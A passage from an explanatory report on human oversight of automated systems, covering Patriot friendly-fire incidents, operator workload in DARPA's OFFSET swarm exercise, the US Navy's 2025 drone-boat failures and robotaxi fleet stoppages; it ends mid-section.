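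Part of the reason was administrative. When a test exposed an equipment problem, the programme's managers had to produce a plan to correct it before the Army released the equipment. When a test exposed a training problem, the Army's evaluator could only inform the training commands, which did not have to reply. Developers also tended to describe human errors in tests as training problems that someone could fix later. Hawley found that most of these problems never received attention.

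Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. It makes people monitor a system less carefully and accept its recommendations without thinking. The Tornado launch partly fits this definition, since the crew accepted a symbol that would probably have changed if they had waited. But they also had almost no other information, and following the only available source is not always a bias. The F/A-18 launch fits less well. The soldiers trusted the false track, but the tactical director had not decided to fire on it. He was mistaken about what his order would do, so being more sceptical of the radar might not have prevented the launch unless he also knew which mode the batteries were in.

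### More control in the seconds available

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions. Hawley's team also wanted soldiers to be the final decision makers and to have the expertise to question the computer. The Army briefing went further and recommended manual operation.

The argument against this is that crews may not have time to check every track. If checking a track takes ten seconds and a crew has one minute before it must fire, it can check six tracks in sequence. If 20 missiles arrive together, 14 go unchecked. In semi-automatic mode, those 14 get through unless the crew authorises shots without checking. In automatic mode, the system fires at them without human judgement.

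Hawley accepts that defending against a mass attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust automation too little can also cause failure. He objects that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a person can influence its decisions.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force went to the opposite extreme and withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get that permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done.

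More human control is therefore most useful where it takes no time during an attack. Before a war, people can narrow the missile criteria to match the enemy's weapons. They can also set safe return corridors for aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended, and decide which batteries should hold fire when many friendly aircraft are flying. During an engagement, the display could show an object's speed beside its symbol, so the crew wouldn't need to open another page. Even with these changes, crews could not always take a second look, and the Defense Science Board expected future wars to combine missile and aircraft attacks, which makes it harder to choose one setting for the whole battle.

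A person's approval has little value if that person can't judge whether the system has identified a radar track correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision to fire. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### What changed, and what had not by 2017

The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of failure. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence reported that it was carrying out the recommendations. The RAF also planned to have newer identification equipment on all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007, according to FlightGlobal.

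The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command centres and improved software for identifying, classifying and matching tracks. The radios connected battalions to higher headquarters. They would not by themselves have helped the battery that shot down the Tornado, because its weak communications link was with its own battalion.

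The Army then tested new software together with a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post that could take over firing decisions from the two soldiers in the truck. Hawley's team observed the preparations and the test, which ended in 2006. Soldiers completed the scheduled training without reaching the required standard, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent during the test. Some of the conditions from 2003 also recurred, including lost tracks, wrongly matched tracks and broken network connections. Even so, the request to release the software mostly left out the human performance problems.

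By 2017 Hawley saw some improvement. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. But the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in software tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

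Air defences other than Patriot have also shot down friendly aircraft since 2003. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, an error that investigators considered entirely avoidable, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six airmen survived, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that month that the suspected shooter was a Kuwaiti fighter, not a missile battery.

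## One operator and a hundred robots in the DARPA OFFSET trials

Well before anyone put one person in charge of a hundred robots, researchers had a simple estimate of how many a person could run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long it can work acceptably without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, called the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out, and gave an equation for it. In its usual form,

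fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1,

where interaction time is how long the operator needs to get a robot going again. A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can run ten.

This assumes that robots ask for help one at a time, that the operator knows at once which one to help, and that one robot's work doesn't affect another's. It also leaves the operator with no free time. If one of the ten robots needs three minutes of help instead of one, each of the other nine waits two minutes for its turn, and together they lose 18 minutes. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that when other researchers added waiting time to the equation, the number of vehicles one person could manage fell by 36% to 67%, which would reduce ten robots to between three and six.

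The equation counts individual robots, but an operator can also command groups, which makes controlling a hundred robots more plausible than it suggests. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used terms from sport in its swarm programme, OFFSET, calling a mission a "game" and a tactic a "play". The operator starts a play with one order, and software assigns robots to it. If each play uses five drones and needs one minute of attention in every ten, an operator can run ten plays at once, for a total of 50 drones. A survey of human-swarm research, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), describes a foraging experiment in which the number of human instructions did not change significantly with the size of the swarm.

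Plays also break the assumption that robots are independent, because 50 drones that take off on a few orders share the same air, radio network and landing area. If the software that runs the plays stops working, the operator must go back to handling the robots one at a time, which would take 50 minutes for 50 drones at one minute each.

### The final exercise at Fort Campbell

OFFSET ended with a field exercise in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*, the programme envisioned small infantry units using large teams of air and ground robots in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commanders of one of the two teams that took part and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

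The team had planned to bring at least 250 vehicles but had 183, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). These were 139 small multi-rotor drones and 44 ground robots, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. On many shifts the team added simulated vehicles, which took the same commands and appeared on the same display as the real ones. The vehicles searched for printed tags that stood for clues, bombs and hostile fighters. Some tags could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to give up its task until a medic revived it.

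The commander worked in a room with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. Some orders came from a mission plan the team had written beforehand, and the commander issued many more during a shift. The commander triggered each phase of the plan with a signal, and a program called the dispatcher passed the tasks to suitable vehicles. Surveying a building, for example, took four drones for the walls and one for the roof. The commander could hold back a phase, stop a task, send a vehicle home, assign a new task, or "nudge" a stuck vehicle a short distance so it could look for a new path. A synthetic voice announced failed tasks.

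One person commanded the swarm, but many other team members placed the vehicles, changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and ran the dispatcher. A team leader sometimes told the commander which tasks to issue. The other OFFSET team divided its people into five roles, including a swarm commander, a separate swarm operator and a swarm health engineer, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

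### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues studied two commanders, both developers of the system who had been on the project since 2017. They collected data on 12 shifts, four of which used only simulated vehicles because of rain. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these readings into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

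Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the normal scores alone.) The longest continuous period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. No score was low enough to count as underload.

Workload did not simply follow the number of vehicles:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Scores in overload | Commander's own average rating, out of 100 |
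|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% | 22 |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% | 44 |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Changed repeatedly; 81 real and 30 simulated near the end | 6.1% | 33 |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% | 38 |

The algorithm gave the shift in the top row the highest average workload of all 12, but the commander rated it the lightest, which casts doubt on the measure. Adams and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses that could produce this mismatch. The headset had no eye tracker, so they filled in visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. On some shifts they had to fill in speech workload as well. The noise meter kept failing, and stress seems to have inflated the physical part of the score. Because the visual score was constant,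 it also couldn't show when the commander had the most to look at. The 3% is therefore a rough figure, and the events behind the peaks are more informative.

On 16 November, senior visitors came to watch, and the team wanted as many vehicles in the air as possible. After a launch, the commander normally left blocked vehicles to resolve the problem themselves, but this time started issuing orders within minutes to clear them. The commander was overloaded for 16% of the 35-minute visit. The highest workload score of the exercise, 70, came at 10:07, as the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those flying home had finished their tasks or been neutralised. A longer spell of overload, lasting three minutes and 35 seconds, came after the visitors had left, when the commander was again trying to work out which vehicles were still active.

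Choosing vehicles by hand could also overload the commander. The dispatcher would assign real and simulated drones to the same request, so the commander had to select drones individually when only simulated ones were supposed to move. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. One commander described feeling "red lined" in such periods, with no attention left for the mission as a whole.

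### When the network failed

The longest overload came on 17 November, just after the team switched to 30 simulated vehicles. The radio network had been failing since the start of the shift. Each network restart also required restarting the dispatcher and every vehicle, and the commander was issuing orders that had no effect.

At 13:31 the team launched its plan with real drones, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour. The commander's display wasn't receiving vehicle positions. Almost at once, 3DR Solo drones, an older model, began falling out of the sky. Team members urged the commander to recall the rest, but the commander couldn't issue the orders until the data link was working again. The commander began recalling them at 13:37.

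According to Adams and colleagues, the wind most likely tilted the Solos beyond a configured limit, at which point they stopped correcting their balance. If so, this was a common-cause failure, since several drones of the same design met the same wind. Recalling all the Solos was a sensible response, but the commander first had to restore the data link, and the recall began about six minutes after the launch. The workload scores rose during this period, but they are a poor guide to how serious the situation was, because an operator who can't send orders may have little to do.

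On other shifts, network trouble delayed the position data by 30 seconds or more, but the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," one commander said. An order based on a map that is 30 seconds old can reach a drone that has already finished its task, turned back or moved into another drone's path.

### How many robots were working

"A hundred robots" describes the vehicles the commander could call on over a shift, and some were simulated. On 16 November the team had 91 real vehicles ready and deployed 74 of them, many more than once. The commander reached 103 different vehicles only after the simulated ones joined. The number working at any moment was smaller, because the drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and the tags neutralised many drones soon after launch. The simulated vehicles were also easier to command, because they carried out every task automatically and never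 got in the way of the real ones.

On 18 November the two commanders had 140 real vehicles and deployed 110 vehicles in all, but they split the town between them. One found the shared shift easier, while the other found it harder, partly because it was difficult to tell whose order had caused something near the boundary. Adding a second operator to cope with a fault brings this extra problem.

Brown and Adams studied what happened when so many drones shared one launch area. Satellite positioning could be off by up to five metres, and a drone that couldn't find a clear path had to hover and keep replanning, which used up its battery. On 16 November, 241 blockages lasted a minute or less, 195 of them under 30 seconds, and very few lasted longer.

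Minutes with more new orders also had more new blockages, with a correlation of 0.45. Any order that launches drones adds traffic, so this correlation doesn't show that the commander's corrections caused the blockages. When Brown and Adams reran the mission plan 20 times in simulation without a commander, they found almost the same correlation. In each run, the simulated drones also cleared about 200 blockages without help, each in under 30 seconds. Most of the blockages that the real commander worked to clear would probably have cleared by themselves.

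Earlier simulations with 60 drones tested ways to prevent jams. Parking the drones four or five metres apart instead of two reduced the total time they spent blocked. Launching in two or three waves usually helped too, but more waves could make things worse. In one mock town, the tightest spacing produced the fewest blockages, because jammed drones stayed where they were and never got far enough to meet new ones. An operator who saw only the number of blocked drones could have concluded that this spacing worked best, even though it caused the worst jam.

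The drones' fallback state added to the traffic. A drone that had finished its task, run low on battery or been neutralised flew back to its starting point. This kept drones near the people with fresh batteries, but it also sent them into the same small area from which others were taking off.

### What two commanders can show

The exercise shows that an expert can launch and redirect a swarm of this size for hours in a realistic setting, which the fan-out estimate would not have predicted. It is much weaker evidence about routine command. Even if only half of trained operators could do the job, two chosen at random would both succeed one time in four. The two operators here had also built the system, and they had colleagues who could repair it during a shift.

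Ordinary operators may have a lower workload if the task is simpler. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of people supervising delivery drones, found that estimated workload stayed well below 60 in every condition. Workload tended to be highest during the first uneventful task and to fall with each later one.

The exercise did not show what a commander would do about a fault that spreads, because nobody planted a false report in the shared picture to see whether the commander would notice it. The printed tags were easy for the cameras to recognise, and Adams and colleagues expect real objects to produce more false identifications and possibly more work. A drone that mistook a parked van for a hostile vehicle could draw others towards it while every task appeared to be going normally, and the commander's workload might stay low throughout.

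An average over a whole shift can't settle this either, because the commander may be needed for only three minutes in a hundred and be overloaded during those same three minutes.

### When it pays to wait

A swarm can benefit from neglect, although fan-out treats it as eventually harmful. After an order, the robots need time to spread out, regroup or agree on a direction, and a new order that arrives too early can leave them worse off than the same order given later. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) studied the timing of such orders in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*.

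Suppose eight drones are gathering at a meeting point before moving to a valley four minutes away. Five have arrived, and three are a minute behind and out of radio range. If the operator orders the group to move now, the five reach the valley after four minutes, while the other three miss the order and wait at the meeting point. If the operator notices they are missing when the five reach the valley, and sends them on, they arrive after eight minutes. If the operator had waited one minute before giving the order, all eight would have arrived after five minutes.

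Waiting longer than a minute would gain nothing. Waiting at all is a mistake if five drones are enough and the matter is urgent, or if the swarm is settling on something false, as the healthy drones did in the earlier stuck-sensor example. An operator watching a map can't always tell whether a swarm is still sorting itself out or going wrong.

Knowing how long blockages usually take to clear helps a commander decide when to step in. On 16 November, waiting 30 seconds before helping a blocked drone would have spared the commander about four in five of the blockages that lasted up to a minute. The rest would have been the ones most likely to need help.

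Experiments support some restraint by operators. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) reviews studies in which swarms needed operators in places with many obstacles and narrow passages, but did worse when the operator controlled them so much that their own software could not take effect. In a foraging study it describes, swarms without an operator did best in simple surroundings.

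The kind of order an operator gives also matters. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people guided a swarm through a helper robot that worked like a sheepdog. They did better and reported less workload when they ordered ready-made manoeuvres than when they steered the helper directly. They still wanted to be able to take over the steering if the swarm split or scattered. Direct control is most useful at those moments, but the operator is also likely to be busiest then.

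### Experiments on stepping in

*Should we get involved?* (2025) simulated teams of four, six, eight and ten robots doing nuclear clean-up work under central or decentralised control. It compared how the teams performed when a person stayed out, collaborated with the robots or intervened in their work. Collaboration shortened the time to complete a request and intervention lengthened it, at every team size. Larger teams finished faster, and the type of control mattered only in small teams.

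The "operator" was software and there were no human participants, so the result depends on how the designers thought a person would behave. A longer completion time isn't necessarily a reason not to intervene. In nuclear work, a slow intervention that prevents an accident is well worth the delay.

Bahodi and colleagues had novices watch simulated robots follow planned routes on a map and correct those that strayed. They tested teams of three and six robots, each with and without explicit warnings in a list beside the map. Every five seconds another robot went off course, and it could stop altogether if it didn't find its way back. Participants tended to fixate on the warnings when they had them. Task difficulty also affected how willing they were to let the robots act by themselves.

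The teams of three and six robots had the same total number of faults, so the larger team was harder to watch but didn't break down more often. A real fleet of twice the size would usually have about twice the faults. The fixation on warnings is also a concern for a shared picture, because a false track that looks normal triggers no warning, and someone watching the list of warnings will probably look at the map less. This is related to the automation bias that Hawley described in Patriot crews, though here the operator would be trusting the absence of a warning.

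Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, address a different question: who should deal with a failure once the robot has asked for help? Their method estimates each operator's physical ability, mental ability and responsiveness, and updates the estimates after every repair. It then gives the failure to the operator with the highest value of

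capability × (R − C), with R = u(1 + τ) / (1 + u).

Here u is the urgency of the failure, from 0 to 1, τ is higher for operators who have been faster in the past, and C is the operator's share of all the repair time so far. Speed therefore counts for more when a failure is urgent. An operator who averages 30 seconds has a τ of 0.7, and one who averages 65 seconds has a τ of 0.35. The faster operator's advantage in R is 0.175 when u is 1 but only about 0.03 when u is 0.1, so a modest difference in workload is enough to send a less urgent failure to the slower operator.

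The simulation had one operator beside the robot, who took 10 to 50 seconds per failure, and one remote operator, who took 40 to 90. Over 20 trials of 100 failures each, the team resolved 95% within the time limit, compared with 78% when the program assigned failures at random. The local operator always succeeded under both methods, while the remote operator's success rate rose from 55% with random assignment to 82%. By these figures, the local operator received about 72% of the failures under the better method, and because those repairs were quicker, the two operators worked for roughly the same amount of time.

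Genua and colleagues also tested the method with people. A nursing robot collected medicines while a local and a remote participant solved Sudoku puzzles and helped the robot when it got stuck. The robot spent less time idle than with random assignment.

Choosing the right operator helps much less when many robots fail at once. Suppose ten robots stop together, and the local operator takes 30 seconds to fix each one while the remote operator takes 65, their average times in the simulation. Within 100 seconds, the longest time limit simulated, the local operator can fix three robots and the remote operator one. The other six miss the limit however the software assigns them, and they form a queue. Similar queues have troubled operators of real robotaxi fleets.

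### Eight drones with the British Army

Recent military trials have used much smaller swarms. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reported in 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones. Dstl had first tested two industry designs in realistic conditions, and Army operators now have the system. More experiments and field tests are planned for 2026 and 2027. Dstl's announcement calls the trials successful but gives no figures on workload, failures or how many people ran the swarm, so it doesn't show whether ordinary soldiers find eight drones easier to run than two developers found a hundred.

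## The US Navy's drone-boat trials of 2025

More is publicly known about what went wrong in the US Navy's 2025 trials of drone boats off California. The trials were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of aerial and maritime drones. According to Reuters, the long-term aim was a fleet that could move in swarms without human command. The Navy's main boat was the GARC, a 16-foot craft from BlackSea Technologies. A rival company, Saronic, makes the Corsair. Two other companies, L3Harris and Anduril, had each written software that let a GARC run by itself, so one boat could combine the work of several suppliers.

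Three tests went wrong between May and July. They are easy to mix up because Reuters covered the June and July tests in one article, and the Wall Street Journal covered the May test in a separate article three months later.

| Month | Boats and software | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May | About 30 boats, with Anduril's software | More than a dozen rejected commands and idled |
| June | One boat under tow, with L3Harris's software | The boat's engine started, and it capsized the towboat |
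| July | One Saronic boat and one BlackSea boat | One stalled and the other ran into it |

### May: a dozen boats idle together

Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal's 27 November 2025 account of the Navy's attempt in May to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and lay dead in the water, a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel towed them to shore through the night and finished at 9 a.m.

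That passage most likely means that the Navy set out to launch about 30 boats and more than a dozen of them idled, though it could also be read as saying that all 30 failed. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* gives the Journal's count of idled boats as over a dozen, while Anduril mentions only "several".

This was almost certainly a common-cause failure, since the boats ran the same software and Anduril attributes the episode to a software fault. Even if each of the 30 boats had a one-in-five chance of breaking down independently that night, the chance of losing 13 or more would be about one in 300. Nothing in the reports suggests that one boat passed the fault to another.

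The boats' fallback state was to idle. This is reasonable for one boat in open water, since a boat that has rejected its orders shouldn't continue at speed. But idle boats drift, and each one needs a tow. With two towboats and an hour per tow, recovering 14 boats takes seven hours. The operators couldn't shorten this with new orders, because the boats were rejecting orders. Of the five things an override needs, the operators lacked a machine that would carry it out.

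The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in a routine follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and listed security and safety violations. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration.

Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the company's public reply. Anduril says that engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed, and argues that large exercises are the right place to find such problems because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. That is a fair defence of testing, but it doesn't explain why so many boats had to be in the water when the problem appeared. If 13 of the 30 had the fault, launching three at random would have exposed it about five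 times in six, and at most three boats would have needed towing.

Launching a few boats first would not reveal a fault that depends on how many are operating. After Navy tests with boats and flying drones in April 2025, a safety report quoted by Marine Link found that the satellite internet service Starlink had struggled with the data needed to control several systems and "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". In August, a global Starlink outage left about two dozen boats adrift off California for nearly an hour, according to The Defense Post's *Starlink Glitch Leaves US Navy Drone Boats Drifting*.

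The August outage and the May failure had different causes, though from the shore both might look like a group of boats that has stopped responding. In August the orders couldn't reach the boats, so a second radio link might have restored control. A second link wouldn't have helped in May, because the boats were receiving orders and rejecting them.

### June: a boat under tow starts its engine

On 23 June, support vessels were towing GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor to test both companies' software. The drones' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a detailed account from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

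One drone with L3Harris's software lurched forward and sped away while still attached to its towboat. It repeatedly sped up and slowed down, and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control. The towboat capsized and threw the captain into the water, and the drone then turned back and sped towards the captain. Another captain, who was towing a different GARC, steered between them, and a third towboat pulled the first captain out. All this took about three minutes. The rescued captain declined medical attention.

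A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent the drone a message that released the safety lock meant to keep it out of autonomy mode. In the first public explanation, a Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, but didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

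The two explanations are consistent, but they don't establish why the drone changed mode. Releasing a lock permits a change of mode but shouldn't cause one, and Manson writes only that autonomy mode had "somehow" turned on. The same message may also have requested autonomy, or the software may already have been waiting for permission to start, in which case the lock would have been the only thing stopping it.

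The operator accidentally sent a command that reached a drone on a tow line. Neither account says that the operator meant it for another boat. The problem spread from the operator to that drone, and then through the line to the towboat. No other drone contributed to it.

### Keeping 80 metres from a boat on the same rope

In autonomy mode, the drone had to keep at least 80 m from every other object. This rule is sensible in open water, but a drone on a tow line shorter than 80 m can't obey it however it moves.

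Suppose the line is 20 m long, and the software sets the drone's speed by the formula v = k(80 − d), where d is the distance to the nearest object in metres and k is a positive constant. A free drone moves away and slows to a stop at 80 m. A drone on the line can get no further than 20 m from the towboat, so the set speed never falls below 60k, and the drone keeps pulling the towboat along behind it. The real program is surely more complicated, but it would fail in much the same way if it treated the towboat as an object that the drone could leave behind.

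A tight line also keeps the drone from moving further out, so it can only move along an arc around the towboat, which matches the semicircling that Manson describes. When the drone is off to one side, the line pulls the towboat sideways and can roll it over. Tug crews call this girting, a familiar danger in ordinary towing.

A harbour adds objects to avoid. In a channel less than 160 m wide, no point is at least 80 m from both banks, so moving away from one side means moving towards the other. This might explain why the drone kept speeding up and slowing down, but it doesn't fully explain why the drone returned towards the captain, which Manson says remains unclear. The distance rule should have kept it away, unless its sensors missed a capsized boat and a swimmer low in the water, or it was avoiding something else.

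A check for nearby vessels before the switch to autonomy mode could have prevented the accident. The towboat was already within 80 m, so the software could have blocked the switch and left the engine in neutral. However, the same check would stop drones from starting close together, which a swarm may need to do.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in a different mode from the one it is in. The person may then give an order that has an unexpected effect, as happened in 2003 when the Patriot officer ordered launchers to ready, apparently without realising that the batteries would fire automatically. The person may also be somewhere that is safe only in the mode they assume, like the towboat captain, who was close to a drone that was supposed to be inert.

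The captain had made no error in believing that autonomy was off, because it was off until someone on the dock changed the drone's state. Remote control makes such confusion more likely because the person who changes the mode and the person in danger can be in different places, and neither may know what the other is doing.

Once the drone moved, the captain had plenty of warning but no control link. The operator could change the drone's state over a link, but had no reason to expect trouble because the lock had been released by accident. Even if the captain could have radioed the dock, someone there would have had only three minutes to identify the right drone and find a command it would obey.

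### A button and a sign

After the investigation, the drones received a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Rival companies would also start sharing safety lessons, which matters when their boats operate in the same harbour.

The button is a physical interlock, a device that prevents an action until someone meets a separate condition. The original safety lock did a similar job in software, but an operator could release it with a remote message, so one mistake at a console was enough to remove the protection. If someone must also press a button on the boat to enable autonomy, the same mistake can't enable it alone.

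Suppose operators accidentally release the software lock once in every 1,000 launches, or about three times in 3,000. If crews wrongly press the physical button before the tow in one launch out of 100, and the two mistakes are independent, the expected number of accidents over those 3,000 launches falls to 0.03. But it goes back up to three if crews get into the habit of pressing every button at the dock to save themselves a trip from boat to boat at sea. The temptation to do this grows with the number of boats.

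The display deals with mode confusion more directly, and a towboat captain can read it without a radio link. However, it shows a change only after it has happened. A GARC can reach 22 knots, or about 11 m a second (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*), so a captain with a 20 m line might have only a few seconds between the change on the display and the first pull.

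Neither fix gives the captain a way to stop the drone, but a hand-held stop control would. A hook that releases the tow line under load would help less, because it would protect the towboat but leave the drone loose in the harbour. The stop control could go off by accident, but this would do no harm because the engine should already be in neutral.

US Coast Guard investigators made related recommendations after an autonomous vessel in test mode struck a rowing scull. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that they advised owners to review operator training and consider a minimum number of observers. They especially stressed crewing, training and procedures for tests that require reducing a vessel's safety features. An observer beside the boat can notice a wrong mode that an operator ashore has missed, but still needs a way to intervene.

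### July: a stopped boat in another's path

The July test was meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, but one of them stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the idle one on its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and identified one boat as GARC-096 from its markings. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from Saronic, but Reuters does not say which stalled.

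This is the only one of the three incidents in which a fault in one drone boat affected another. The stalled boat became a physical obstacle, and there is no evidence that it sent the other boat a false position or a bad command. Any stationary object in the same place, such as a buoy, might have had the same effect.

The stall can't be the whole explanation, because an autonomous boat should avoid an obstacle. Perhaps the moving boat's sensors didn't detect the idle one, or its avoidance software was off or malfunctioning. It could also have relied on an old message that showed the idle boat still moving, in which case the fault passed through shared data. Investigators could check this by comparing the messages the moving boat received with its sensor records.

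A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July incidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. These breakdowns were between a boat's own equipment and another company's program, not between two boats. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*, which covers only the June capsizing, repeats the explanation. The source described both incidents together, so it is unclear how much of the explanation applies to each.

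When the first boat stalled, the people running the test had to repair it and, more urgently, keep the other boats away from it. A GARC at full speed covers 80 m in about seven seconds, which is far too little time for someone busy with a software fault to notice a collision course, select the right boat and stop it. Stopping every moving boat as soon as one stalls would avoid this problem but would interrupt the test. It would also leave the whole group adrift, which is safe only if no other traffic is nearby, and that is rarely true for robotaxis stopped on a city street.

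### Contracts and official findings

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that after the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause or the causes of the accidents. The timing of the pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software caused the collision. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product and told Manson that the operator who made the June mistake was not its employee.

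The Navy's purchasing office for drone boats also came under review because of a series of setbacks, according to four of Reuters' sources. The Navy had already dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, before the July collision, citing a loss of confidence after its inspector general substantiated a complaint.

In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, published a critical report on the Navy's autonomous systems. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*, explains that it is the unclassified version of a report from March 2025. The findings therefore predate all three incidents and can't be an assessment of them. The office's main warning is that the Navy may fail to meet the fleet's urgent needs unless senior leaders act quickly. Pressure to move faster makes it harder to launch a few boats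 first or stop a test whenever a boat stalls.

### Drone boats in 2026

Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline, far fewer than planned. According to Manson, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat at the time of the June accident. On 17 July 2026, a Navy unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the side of a decommissioned warship off Hawaii. The explosion left a large hole at the waterline while a second GARC filmed, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). Earlier that month, US Central Command had used three Corsairs to strike a naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran, which Barrett describes as the first American use of sea drones in combat.

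These operations show that the boats can carry a weapon to a target. They show less about the problems of 2025, which came from launching many boats, changing modes and keeping moving boats away from stopped ones. Operators can drive a GARC manually or have it follow a target by radar, so a boat can hit a stationary hulk with little autonomy and no coordination with other boats.

A demonstration near Long Beach, California, came closer to those problems. Anduril and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai ran a 368-ton vessel for about three and a half hours on a combination of Lattice and Hyundai's navigation software. According to the companies, as reported in The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, the trial included coordinated operations with several vessels and emergency responses to system failures, and control stations ashore monitored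 it. The trial is relevant to the June and July incidents because it required two companies' programs to work together, but a short demonstration by the suppliers is weak evidence of how the combination will behave in routine use.

The Navy is moving to larger boats. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that a medium-sized drone boat deployed for the first time in October 2026, with the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt. A larger boat is a bigger obstacle if it stalls, and it is harder to tow.

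Other traffic can keep clear of the boats only if someone knows they are there. Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* reports that the Coast Guard has found uncrewed vessels operating in and near major West Coast port approaches without first coordinating with the officers responsible for those ports. If one of those vessels stalls in a shipping lane, the port may not learn of it until a ship that had to swerve reports it.

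## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

Two fleets of driverless taxis stopped on city streets within four months of each other. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left cars belonging to Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, standing at intersections. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan.

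Robotaxis are a looser team than drones searching a hillside. A central service assigns trips, and each car drives its own route using its own sensors. The cars share software, a connection to the company and a small remote staff who help in situations the software can't handle confidently. Most of what happened in both cities was therefore common-cause failure. In San Francisco, the power cut put out the traffic signals for every Waymo car in the area. Some problems also spread from car to car, because a stopped car could block the one behind it and each request for help lengthened the wait for the other cars.

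### Permission to cross

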